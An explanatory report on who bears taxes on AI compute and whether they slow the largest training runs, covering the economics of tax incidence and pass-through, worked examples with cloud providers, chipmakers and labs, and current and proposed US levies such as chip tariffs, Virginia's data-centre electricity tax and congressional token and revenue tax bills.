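# Who Bears a Tax on AI Compute, and Does It Slow the Largest Training Runs?

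## What is a compute tax, and what does it mean to bear one?

A compute tax is a levy on the computing work behind artificial intelligence. The industry calls this work "compute" and measures it in arithmetic operations, hours of chip time or money spent. A government could tax AI chips, the use of data centres (the buildings full of servers where AI models run) or the computation itself. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces the idea partly to an older debate over "robot taxes", in which economists asked whether tax systems favour machines over workers. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out a wider range of options for American governments, most of which tax something other than compute, such as land, data, profits or layoffs.

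The company that owes a compute tax may not be the one that bears its cost. A cloud provider can raise its prices to cover the tax, an AI developer that rents from it can raise its own prices in turn, and a buyer with enough bargaining power can make its supplier absorb some of the cost. Which companies can shift the tax, and to whom, depends on how the industry is structured.

### From the customer's dollar to the chip factory

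Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a convenient example for tracing how money moves through an AI company because it published a prospectus in October 2026, before a planned public share sale. It is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. Subscribers pay a flat fee, such as $20 a month for the Claude Pro plan. Businesses and software developers mostly pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about three-quarters of an English word. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, the Sonnet 5.5 model costs $2 per million tokens a customer sends and $10 per million tokens the model produces. Payment by use brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

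A lab can spend much of its revenue on compute. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, about 58% of its $17.0 billion revenue, according to Sacra. The share was about 48% a quarter earlier, based on figures in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A share that changes by ten percentage points in three months can't be treated as an industry constant, but compute is clearly a large enough expense that a lab would notice a large tax on it.

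The lab spends this money on training runs, which produce models, and on inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Customers buy inference, but their payments also finance training. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. The total compute bill was nearly four times as large, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the difference went into developing future models, work that no customer had ordered and that does not appear in token sales.

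Anthropic rents its compute, mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These cloud providers own data centres and the chips inside them, and sell time on the chips to labs and ordinary businesses. They use the rent to pay for buildings, electricity and chips.

The chips come from designers such as Nvidia, which sells processors to cloud providers and to the firms that assemble servers. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* compares that cost with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000 for the B200, one of Nvidia's main AI chips. Manufacturing therefore accounts for 16% to 21% of the price of the chip alone. The rest has to cover research and software as well as profit, and Epoch AI points out that Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, probably at lower margins.

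The factories are at the far end of the supply chain. Memory makers supply the fast memory that accounts for about half the B200's production cost. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, for about $900 a chip, and joins them to the memory for another $1,100. Packages that fail at this step waste their dies and memory too, which adds roughly $1,000 to the cost of each good chip.

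Companies often operate at more than one link of this chain. Google designs its own AI chips, runs data centres, trains the Gemini models and rents compute to Anthropic, a direct rival. Amazon sells Anthropic chips and cloud capacity under a commitment of more than $100 billion over a decade, resells Claude to its own business customers, and held a stake in the lab worth about $74 billion on paper, according to Fortune (2026). When Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, which economists call self-supply, it pays no rent, so there is no invoice to tax.

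### Where a tax could attach

A government could step in at any of these links, and its choice decides which kinds of computing the tax covers.

| Point in the chain | What the government would measure | What the tax would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Sale, import or export of chips | Number of chips, or their price | Chips for training and for inference alike |
| Operation of a data centre | Electricity or water, as a stand-in for use | All work in the building, self-supply included |
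| Rental of compute | Hours of chip time, or the rental bill | Training and inference on rented machines |
| Sale of AI services | Tokens, or the lab's revenue | Mainly inference |

Faivre and Cen worry about gaps in the taxes in the last two rows. A token tax applies only when somebody uses a model, so it misses most of the computation that produced the model. A tax on compute rentals also covers training, but a large firm can avoid it by building its own data centre. The law could close that gap by taxing internal use too. Faivre and Cen note that such a tax would have to be a fixed sum per unit, since internal use has no price on which to charge a percentage.

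Ramzanali lists who would pay each group of taxes. Data-centre operators, owners and investors, along with cloud providers, would pay data-centre taxes; operators and chip traders would pay chip taxes; and AI companies and their business users would pay taxes on AI products. The list is a good guide to who would be billed, but it can't establish who would ultimately bear the cost.

### Who gets the bill and who bears the cost

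Legal liability is the legal duty to pay a tax. Sometimes one party owes the tax and another sends it to the government, as with a sales tax that shoppers owe and shops remit. Incidence, by contrast, is how the tax's real cost is divided among buyers, sellers, owners and workers once prices have adjusted.

A hypothetical market shows why legal liability for a tax can differ from its incidence. Cloud providers rent out blocks of chip time for $100 each, and labs rent 1,000 blocks a day. For each $1 increase in the full cost of a block, including any tax, labs want 10 fewer blocks a day. For each $1 decrease in what providers keep per block after tax, they offer 15 fewer. The government then introduces a tax of $10 a block.

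Suppose it bills the providers. If they kept the price at $100, they would take home $90 and offer only 850 blocks, while labs still wanted 1,000. The shortage drives the price up to $106. At that price, providers keep $96 after tax, and the number of blocks they offer matches the 940 that labs want.

Suppose the government instead bills the labs. At a listed price of $100, a block would cost them $110 with the tax, so they would want only 900 blocks, while providers would still offer 1,000. The unsold capacity drives the listed price down to $96. Labs then pay $96 to the provider and $10 to the government.

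| | Government bills the provider | Government bills the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price | $106 | $96 |
| Lab's full cost per block | $106 | $106 |
| Provider's takings per block | $96 | $96 |
| Blocks rented per day | 940 | 940 |
| Tax revenue per day | $9,400 | $9,400 |

Only the listed price differs. Labs bear $6 of the tax and providers $4 in both cases, because the split depends on how strongly each side reacts to price. *Who Ultimately Pays the Tax*, a passage from a Macmillan economics textbook, demonstrates this standard result with a one-dollar tax on baskets of apples.

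The providers may be able to pass on their $4. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, gives the example of a retailer passing a tax on butter back to the wholesaler, the manufacturer or the dairy farmer. A cloud provider might likewise press Nvidia for cheaper chips. People ultimately bear the whole tax, so whatever a company doesn't shift to customers or suppliers reduces its owners' returns or its employees' pay.

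The result depends on some conditions that the AI industry does not fully meet. One is that prices are free to move. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of that sum however little it uses. If such a contract fixes the price and makes no provision for new taxes, whoever is billed for the tax bears it until renewal. Forlini gives terms of one to 20 years for the bulk of the lab's compute deals, so prices could take a long time to adjust.

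The tax also has to be the same sum whoever owes it, which is true of a fixed $10 tax but not of a percentage tax. *The Legal Incidence of Ad Valorem Taxes Matters* (Schroyen and Pauwels, 2024) shows that sales fall further when the seller owes a percentage tax than when the buyer owes one at the same rate. This is because a seller's 10% applies to a price that already includes the tax, whereas a buyer's 10% applies to the lower, pre-tax price. The government would have to charge buyers about 11.1% to match a 10% tax on sellers.

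Finally, the tax has to cost the same to collect from either side and be equally hard for either to evade. A tax authority can audit a few chip designers more easily than thousands of firms that rent chip time, some of them abroad. If half the renters never reported their use, a tax on renters would in effect be smaller, and the symmetry in the table would no longer hold.

### Three aims for one levy

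People who propose taxes on AI want different things from them. Some want revenue. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, start from the fact that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, a base that shrinks if AI displaces workers. They would still not tax compute, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and prefer taxes on AI services that final consumers buy. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an Anthropic advisory council. The lab had no input into the analysis.)

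A second aim is redistribution from those who gain from AI to those who lose from it. According to the business news site PYMNTS, former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang argues that the biggest AI companies pay too little tax for the wealth they generate, and wants the proceeds of an AI tax to go directly to ordinary people. Whether this plan works can depend on who bears the tax. If labs recover all of it through higher prices, the money comes from their customers, who include some of the people the plan is meant to help.

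The third aim is to slow AI down. Some supporters worry about jobs. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted in a critic's essay, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, has called a compute tax a sensible lever for slowing automation. Others worry about the danger from very capable models. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* calls for a tax on training runs that rises more than proportionally with their scale, arguing that the largest runs pose the most danger. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) recommends a hard cap on the compute that AI companies put into research, with a progressive tax below the cap. Opponents largely agree that a compute tax would have a slowing effect. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* warns that it could slow innovation.

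A single tax can partly serve all three aims, but it cannot serve them all well. Gordon and Patel argue in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that a tax that sharply cuts AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow AI. The conflict is milder at modest rates, since the hypothetical tax above raised $9,400 a day and also removed 60 blocks. It grows as the tax is raised to slow AI further, and a tax high enough to stop an activity entirely raises no revenue.

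Revenue is therefore the wrong measure of how well a tax slows AI. If labs and providers in the example both reacted twice as strongly to price, labs would still bear $6 and providers $4, but rentals would fall by 120 blocks instead of 60, and revenue would drop to $8,800. A finance ministry would consider this a worse result, but the tax would be twice as effective at reducing compute use.

Even total compute is only a rough measure, because a lab facing more expensive chip time could cut back on small experiments or free accounts and leave its largest training run as planned. The relevant measure is the compute used in the largest runs compared with what labs would have used without the tax, because in a growing industry a run can be smaller than it would have been and still be larger than last year's. Gordon and Patel observe that the base of a compute tax shrinks as training becomes more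 efficient, so a lab may eventually use less taxed compute to produce an equally capable model.

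## Which compute levies exist or have been proposed, and whom do they bill?

As of December 2026, the United States has only a few taxes on AI compute. The federal government charges duties on certain chips, and Virginia taxes the electricity that data centres use. Members of Congress have proposed taxes later in the supply chain, on data-centre revenue, tokens and the data that models generate, but none has become law. A few writers outside government want taxes that would slow AI.

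Korinek and Lockwood distinguish taxes on a stock from taxes on a flow. The stock is the equipment a company owns, such as chips, and the flow is the service that equipment yields over time, such as tokens. A duty on a chip is charged once and gives the owner no reason to run the chip less afterward. A tax on electricity or tokens grows with every hour of use and is close to zero for an idle chip.

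### Chips

Ramzanali puts tariffs and export fees on AI chips under one heading, and the two have become hard to separate in practice.

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The sellers owed the money. Critics objected that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. That December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

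In January 2026 Trump gave the government a way to collect its share by imposing a 25% tariff, on national-security grounds, on a narrow class of advanced chips that includes the H200. Importers owe the tariff, and chips made in Taiwan count as imports if they stop in the United States for testing on their way to China. As issued, the tariff exempted chips for American data centres, start-ups, research and several other domestic uses, so a lab that trains its models in the United States could buy its chips free of the tariff.

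### Electricity

Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, has gone further than any other state. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) charges data-centre operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 1, 2026 to July 1, 2028. An operator is anyone who owns, operates or occupies a data centre. If several companies qualify at one site, the one responsible for the utility account owes the tax. Operators also owe the tax on power they generate themselves.

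The tax is small compared with the cost of AI computing. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 90 days would use 216 million kilowatt-hours and add about $2.4 million to the operator's tax bill. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion in one quarter.

A cap weakens the tax further. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. Collections reach the cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If Virginia's data centres used 80 billion kilowatt-hours, they would pay $880 million and get back $280 million (less the cost of administration), for a net tax of about 0.75 cents per kilowatt-hour. Above the cap, growth does not raise the industry's total bill, but an operator that expands while others do not still pays more because its share rises.

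The tax was a compromise. Virginia's Senate had voted to end a sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment early, but later suggested a fee instead. Senator L. Louise Lucas, who chairs the Senate's finance committee, still preferred ending the exemption. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* quotes her as saying the fee would help mitigate the industry's environmental impact. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the final budget on June 30, according to the law firm Williams Mullen's client notice, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

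That budget kept the exemption through 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the result essentially what industry lobbyists asked for, and estimates that the exemption costs the state roughly three times the most the new tax can raise, which would put the exemption's cost at around $1.8 billion a year. Together, the two provisions still give data centres a net tax break, which is largest for companies that replace their equipment often, as AI companies do.

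Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a similar federal tax in August 2026. Her bill, H.R. 10102, would charge data centres with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies taxing 176 billion kilowatt-hours annually. The money could pay for affordable housing, public lands, infrastructure and hazardous waste clean-up. While both taxes were in force, a Virginia operator would owe 2.1 cents per kilowatt-hour before any refund.

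Electricity is easy to meter, but it is only a rough proxy for compute. An electricity tax would be half as much per operation on a newer chip that does twice as much arithmetic with the same power. Meter readings also don't show whether a building is used to train a model, answer customers' requests or host websites.

### Data-centre revenue

In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a plan for an excise tax on data centres' gross receipts, meaning their revenue before any deduction for costs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) calls for a "low single-digit rate" but doesn't give a number. The staff promised draft legislation for the autumn, but none appears to have come out by early December.

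The operator would owe the tax. This is usually the company that runs the building and can sell its services, whether or not it owns the site. The staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments at companies that don't sell AI or cloud services, and small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies. Data centres with older equipment would also owe less. If a fifth of a data centre's assets, by original cost, dated from before 2024, its tax would fall by a fifth. The largest companies would not get this discount.

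Much of the paper deals with companies that use their own data centres. The staff would calculate a price for this use from costs, rather than charge the fixed sum per unit that Faivre and Cen consider necessary. They would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to annual expenses such as wages, rent and electricity, then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The tax would apply to this figure or to actual receipts, whichever was greater.

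A revenue tax could apply to a training run that brings in no revenue if officials calculate deemed receipts from the company's costs. In an invented example, a company trains its own models in its own data centre and sells nothing from it. Officials add a 20% margin to $600 million of asset costs and $300 million of annual expenses, which gives deemed receipts of $1.08 billion. At a rate of 3%, the company owes $32.4 million.

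The minimum would apply only to large companies. The staff suggest covering every data centre owned, leased or operated by a company whose data-centre assets cost more than $25 billion. They would also cover any data centre that provides more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on such services. Judging by its compute bill, Anthropic would easily meet the $2 billion threshold, but its cloud provider would receive the tax bill.

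The paper also proposes ending several tax breaks for new data centres, including bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had proposed a similar change in July. Leddy quotes the Tax Foundation, a research group, warning that neither proposal covers foreign data centres and that both could push investment overseas. Wyden's staff have not decided how to treat foreign sites, but they have decided to tax data centres in space that serve American customers.

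### Tokens

On August 6, 2026, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax AI companies on their models' output or earnings. The bill went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means.

Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a company would initially pay either 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliated companies, whichever is larger. These rates apply when unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise as unemployment rises. The so-called token tax is a percentage of value, so a lab that halves its prices would roughly halve its tax per token.

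For a lab that sells all its tokens at market value, the revenue calculation always gives the larger figure. With $100 million of sales, it would owe $3 million on revenue and only $2 million on tokens. The token calculation gives the larger figure when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, which could happen if the lab gave many away to free users or used many itself. It would rarely matter if only sold tokens counted, and the sources differ on which tokens do. Representative Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers to tokens that companies sell, while *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, refers to tokens processed.

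The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to large general-purpose models, with some exclusions for research and non-profit use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have no seller to bill each time somebody uses them. Casar would bill the company that deploys such a model, but only if it uses the model to cut its workforce costs. A tax authority would then have to establish why the company adopted the model, which is much harder than measuring usage.

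All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in fields such as child care and construction. PRIA lists three co-sponsors: Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs and Ro Khanna.

Some people in the industry have accepted the idea of such a tax. Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, while acknowledging that this was against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay a 10% tax on token use.

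### Data that models generate

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on September 24, 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes the bill's three new taxes on the largest technology companies. One would fall on digital advertising revenue, another on AI firms' "excess profits", and the third on AI use, which the government would measure by the data generated. The money would go into a fund for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, to be repaid to the Treasury over time. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

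The bill's tax on AI use applies to "computational processing", but the bill defines a unit of this as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Leahey (2026), in a post sharing a Bloomberg Tax column on the bill, lists the unit among the bill's "odd choices". Kilobytes measure the size of a file, which is a poor measure of how much arithmetic went into making it.

Ten kilobytes of plain English text is about 1,700 words, or some 2,200 tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $10 per million output tokens, that text would cost about 2.2 cents. A hypothetical tax of a tenth of a cent per ten kilobytes would add about 4.5% to the price. For a small model priced at a tenth as much, the same tax would add 45%, even though the small model does less computing. The tax on a one-megabyte image would be the same as the tax on 170,000 words.

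The unit suits training even less, because much of the computation in a training run adjusts the model's internal numbers and generates no text or images to count. If the aim is to charge companies for the compute they use, operations or chip-hours would be a far closer measure.

### Taxes meant to slow AI

Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* describes a progressive tax on research compute below a hard cap, which would be billed to the company doing the research. Compute used to serve customers would not be taxed. Labs can use the same chips for both, so the government would need reliable records of what each chip was doing, which none of the taxes described above requires.

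Simon Johnson wants a compute tax to slow automation, so his tax would need to cover inference rather than only research, as Calero's does. A business deciding whether to replace an employee with AI considers the price of using a finished model. A tax on inference could change that price immediately, while a tax on research alone would affect it only indirectly, by changing which models reached the market.

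*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* proposes the most narrowly targeted tax, which falls on training runs and rises faster than their scale. These proposals come from essays and public commentary, and no legislature has adopted one.

### Who the sponsors say will pay

Sponsors generally say that large technology companies will pay. Wyden's staff expect the cost to fall mainly on the companies behind the building boom, calling them the "most able to pay". They point out that the biggest cloud companies account for a huge share of data-centre investment. This shows who would receive most of the bills, but the staff don't consider whether those companies could pass the tax on to customers through higher prices.

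Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), a collection of endorsements, contains similar claims. Tucson's mayor, Regina Romero, says AI corporations will pay for workers' training and support. Jason Goldman, a former White House official, says a little more cautiously that because the industry pays, the cost "doesn't fall on workers alone".

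Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed a tax of a "fraction of a cent" on AI use. A campaign spokesperson told Bloomberg Tax that it would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers" (*Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*). Even if a law exempts consumers from the bill, a bank that pays more to run its customer-service chatbot may recover the money from its depositors. Gordon and Patel expect the cost of a token tax to spread through the economy in this way wherever businesses use AI to make other things.

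Casar makes two claims that conflict. He says the bill would make big AI companies "pay their fair share", and his office adds that the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage that companies get when they automate. But the tax can discourage an employer from automating only if it raises the price the employer pays for AI. If the AI companies absorbed the whole tax, that price would stay the same and so would the employer's decision. The tax therefore saves more jobs this way only if AI companies pass more of it on to employers.

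Virginia requires electricity suppliers to list its tax as a separate line on a data-centre operator's bill, which gives the operator an exact figure to pass on to its tenants. Williams Mullen advises data-centre customers, as well as owners and operators, to consider how the tax will affect their costs and contracts.

| Levy and status | Base | Who gets the bill | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip tariff, imposed January 2026 | 25% of the value of certain advanced chips | Importer | National security |
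| China export fee, agreed August 2025 | 15% of revenue from certain chips | Nvidia and AMD | A government share of licensed sales |
| Virginia electricity tax, in force until July 2028 | 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | Utility account holder or self-generator | Contribution to energy and public costs |
| Salinas bill, introduced | 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Data centres above 1 megawatt | Housing, infrastructure and clean-up |
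| Wyden plan, white paper | Low single-digit percentage of gross receipts | Data-centre operator | Help for affected workers and communities |
| Casar bill, in committee | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue | Large AI companies, some users of open-weight models | Job creation and less automation |
| Kelly bill, introduced | Generated data, in units of 10 kilobytes | Largest technology companies | Worker programmes and benefits |
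| Calero proposal, essay | Research compute, at progressive rates below a cap | AI companies | Slower AI progress |
| *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, essay | Training runs, at rates that rise with scale | AI developers | Less danger from the largest runs |

Only the proposals in the last two rows single out training. Calero's covers small experiments as well as large runs, so the other is the only one whose rate depends on the size of an individual run. Wyden's thresholds select large companies, but a company above them would pay the same rate on a data centre that stores photographs as on one that trains a frontier model. Under Casar's bill, a lab that doubled the size of its largest run would owe nothing extra until it sold more.

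## What decides how much of a tax is passed on?

Several sponsors of AI taxes expect large technology companies to bear the cost. Whether they do depends on pass-through, which is how much the buyer's price rises for each extra dollar of tax on the seller. In the earlier example of cloud providers and labs, labs bore $6 of a $10 tax, so pass-through was 60%. The reasoning behind that split gives a general rule for competitive markets, where no single buyer or seller can influence the price.

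### Competitive markets

Economists measure these reactions with elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. In the cloud example, a $1 change on a $100 block changed the labs' demand by 1% and the providers' supply by 1.5%, so the demand elasticity was 1 and the supply elasticity 1.5. (Demand elasticities are strictly negative, since buyers want less at higher prices, but it is simpler to drop the sign.)

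Suppose the government adds a small tax to an untaxed market. The buyers' price rises by part of the tax, and the sellers' takings fall by the rest. Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to their elasticity times their part of the tax, and sellers cut their output in proportion to their elasticity times theirs. The market settles when the two cuts match:

demand elasticity × buyers' part = supply elasticity × sellers' part

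The two parts add up to the whole tax, so the buyers' share of it is:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

In the cloud example, that is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Whichever side finds it harder to change its behaviour bears more of the tax.

The percentage fall in quantity equals the tax as a share of the price, times the product of the two elasticities, divided by their sum. The $10 tax was 10% of the price, so rentals fell by 10% × 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 6%, which accounts for the 60 lost blocks. If the two elasticities swapped values, pass-through would drop to 40%, but rentals would still fall by 6%.

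The extreme cases show how loosely the two results are connected.

| Market | Pass-through | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can't change how much they supply | 0% | Unchanged |
| Sellers can supply any amount at the same unit cost | 100% | Falls, unless demand is fixed |
| Buyers need a fixed amount at any price | 100% | Unchanged |
| Buyers will pay the going price and no more | 0% | Falls, unless supply is fixed |

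Fixed supply matters most for compute, because a new data centre or chip factory takes years to build. Suppose providers own 1,000 blocks of capacity and rent them all out at $100 each. If they raised the price to $101 after the government imposed the $10 tax, labs would rent only 990 blocks and 10 would sit idle. Competition for tenants would bring the price back to $100. Providers would then keep $90 a block, and labs would use as much compute as before.

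Providers accept this as long as $90 covers the cost of running the chips. If electricity and staff cost $30 a block, the other $70 of the original price is rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep the block in use. The government could tax away nearly all of that $70 without removing a block from the market, at least until the chips wear out and their owner has to decide whether to replace them.

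### Sellers that set their own prices

A company with few rivals has some control over its price. *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2013) extends the principles of tax incidence from perfect competition to markets where sellers have this power. In these markets, pass-through depends on the shape of the demand curve as well as on the elasticities of supply and demand.

A monopolist with a straight demand curve and a constant unit cost always passes on half of a per-unit tax. For example, suppose each unit costs $20 to make and the demand curve is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of units sold. The monopolist's profit is (P − 20) × (100 − P), which is greatest at a price of $60, halfway between its cost and the $100 at which nobody buys. A tax of $8 a unit raises its cost to $28 and its most profitable price to $64, so buyers pay $4 more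 per unit.

The monopolist passes on more than the whole tax if demand instead has the same elasticity at every price. Its most profitable price is then a fixed multiple of its cost, e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, it charges double its cost, so the same $8 tax raises its cost from $20 to $28 and its price from $40 to $56, a pass-through of 200%. With an elasticity of 5, pass-through is 125%.

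When demand is a straight line, the customers who remain as the price rises are more sensitive to price. Elasticity is 1.5 at $60 and about 1.8 at $64, which discourages the monopolist from raising the price further. When elasticity is constant, the remaining customers are only as sensitive as before, so the monopolist applies its usual percentage markup to the higher cost.

Weyl and Fabinger combine these cases in one formula, building on Bulow and Pfleiderer (1983), in *A Note on the Effect of Cost Changes on Prices*:

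monopoly pass-through = 1 ÷ [1 + (D − 1)/S + 1/M]

D is the elasticity of demand, and S measures how easily the monopolist can expand output without raising its unit cost. M describes the curvature of demand. It equals 1 for a straight line and −D for demand with constant elasticity. If unit cost is constant, S is infinite and the middle term disappears, which gives the results above. If output is fixed, S and pass-through are both zero, because the monopolist already sells everything it can make at the highest price buyers will pay and can't profitably charge more.

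Curvature is hard to estimate, but Weyl and Fabinger say that pass-through tends to be high for niche products whose value varies widely from buyer to buyer, and lower for practical products that save everyone about the same amount of money. By that logic, a chatbot that saves every call centre a similar sum per call would have lower pass-through than a model that some people use for homework and others use to design drugs.

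A monopolist that passes on 50% of a tax still bears more than the other half. In the straight-line example, its profit drops from $1,600 to $1,296, a loss of $304, while the government collects $288. Customers lose a further $152 in consumer surplus, the gap between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay. The monopolist had already chosen its most profitable price, so it can't recover the tax by changing that price. It still raises the price because the tax makes each sale less profitable.

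Most markets with a few sellers fall somewhere in between. Weyl and Fabinger represent this with a conduct parameter that runs from 0 under perfect competition to 1 under monopoly. For equal sellers that each decide how much to produce, it is 1 divided by their number. With straight-line demand and constant unit cost, a small new tax then has these effects:

| Number of equal sellers | Pass-through | Sellers' loss per $1 of tax revenue | Customers' loss per $1 of tax revenue |
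|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 67% | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| 4 | 80% | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Very many | 100% | $0.00 | $1.00 |

Sellers can even profit from a tax. *Tax Incidence in Differentiated Product Oligopoly* shows that this can happen in the short run when a few companies sell competing versions of a product. It can also happen with identical products. Suppose two equal sellers face a constant demand elasticity of 0.8, so their margin is always 62.5% of the price. When a tax pushes up the price, customers cut their purchases by a smaller percentage than the price rises. They therefore spend more in total, and the sellers keep 62.5% of the larger sum. Each seller had wanted higher prices but feared losing business to the other, and a tax on both raises their prices together.

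Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2021) corrected some of Weyl and Fabinger's formulas in a paper with the same main title, *Pass-Through as an Economic Tool*. The corrections concern price discrimination and competition from outside suppliers, and do not affect the tax formulas above.

### A fixed sum or a percentage

In a competitive market, it makes no difference to prices whether a government charges a per-unit tax, such as $8 a chip, or an ad valorem tax, a percentage of the price, that comes to the same amount. Under market power it does. Adachi and Fabinger (2017), in *Multi-Dimensional Pass-Through and Welfare Measures under Imperfect Competition*, derive the relationship between the two:

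ad valorem pass-through = per-unit pass-through × (1 − conduct parameter ÷ demand elasticity)

Ad valorem pass-through here means the percentage rise in price for each percentage point of tax. In a market with no tax yet, the term in brackets equals the seller's unit cost as a share of its price. For the monopolist with a cost of $20 and a price of $60, that share is one-third.

This is because a percentage tax falls partly on the seller's profit. A 10% tax on profit alone would leave the monopolist with 90% of its profit at any price, so the most profitable price would stay the same. Only the part of the tax that falls on cost gives the monopolist a reason to charge more. A 10% tax on a $60 product collects about $6 a unit but raises the price only about as much as a $2 per-unit tax would.

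In the example, the $8 per-unit tax raises $288, lifts the price from $60 to $64 and cuts sales from 40 units to 36. An ad valorem tax of about 12.2% raises the same $288 but lifts the price only to $61.38 and cuts sales only to 38.6 units.

Adachi and Fabinger conclude that under market power, per-unit taxes do more economic damage per dollar raised than percentage (ad valorem) taxes. In the example, the first dollar raised by a per-unit tax costs companies and customers together about 50 cents more than the government receives, compared with 17 cents for a percentage tax. This calculation counts every lost sale as a harm, but a government that wanted less computing would count some as a success. Casar and Wyden propose percentage taxes, while Virginia charges a fixed sum per kilowatt-hour.

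### A chipmaker and an AI company

Several companies in the AI supply chain may have market power at once. In a simple example, one chipmaker sells to one AI company. Each chip costs $20 to make, and the AI company needs one chip for each unit of service it sells. The AI company has no other costs, and its customers' demand is again P = 100 − Q. The chipmaker sets the chip price, and the AI company decides how many to buy. Joseph Spengler introduced this kind of model in 1950, and Weyl and Fabinger use it to study supply chains.

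The AI company's most profitable price is halfway between what it pays for a chip and $100. If a chip costs $60, for example, the company charges $80 and sells 20 units. The chipmaker can work this out in advance, so it knows that it will sell one fewer chip for each $2 it adds to its price. Its own most profitable price is therefore halfway between its $20 cost and $100, which is $60.

Now the government taxes the chipmaker $8 a chip. The chipmaker's cost rises to $28 a chip, and it raises its price to $64. The AI company then raises its price to $82 and sells 18 units. Each company passes on half of its cost increase, so a quarter of the tax reaches the final price.

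| | Chipmaker's profit | AI company's profit | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | $800 | $400 | $200 |
| After the tax | $648 | $324 | $162 |
| Loss | $152 | $76 | $38 |

The government collects $144 from the chipmaker, which loses $152 in total. The chipmaker recovers $72 of the tax by charging $4 more for each of the 18 chips it still sells, but it forgoes $80 of profit on the two it no longer sells. The AI company pays the extra $72, recovers $36 from its customers and forgoes $40 of profit on its own two lost sales. Customers pay that $36 and lose another $2 of surplus on the two units they no longer buy. These private losses total $266, which is $122 more than the government collects. The difference is the value lost on the two unsold units, which customers valued at more than $80 each and which would have cost $20 each to make.

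As in the cloud example, none of these losses would change if the government billed the buyer instead.

If many companies compete at both stages, the final price falls to the $20 cost of a chip, and customers buy 80 units. The tax then raises the price to $28 and reduces sales to 72. In a third case, one company both makes the chips and sells the AI service, as the monopolist in the earlier example might, and the tax also covers the chips it makes for itself.

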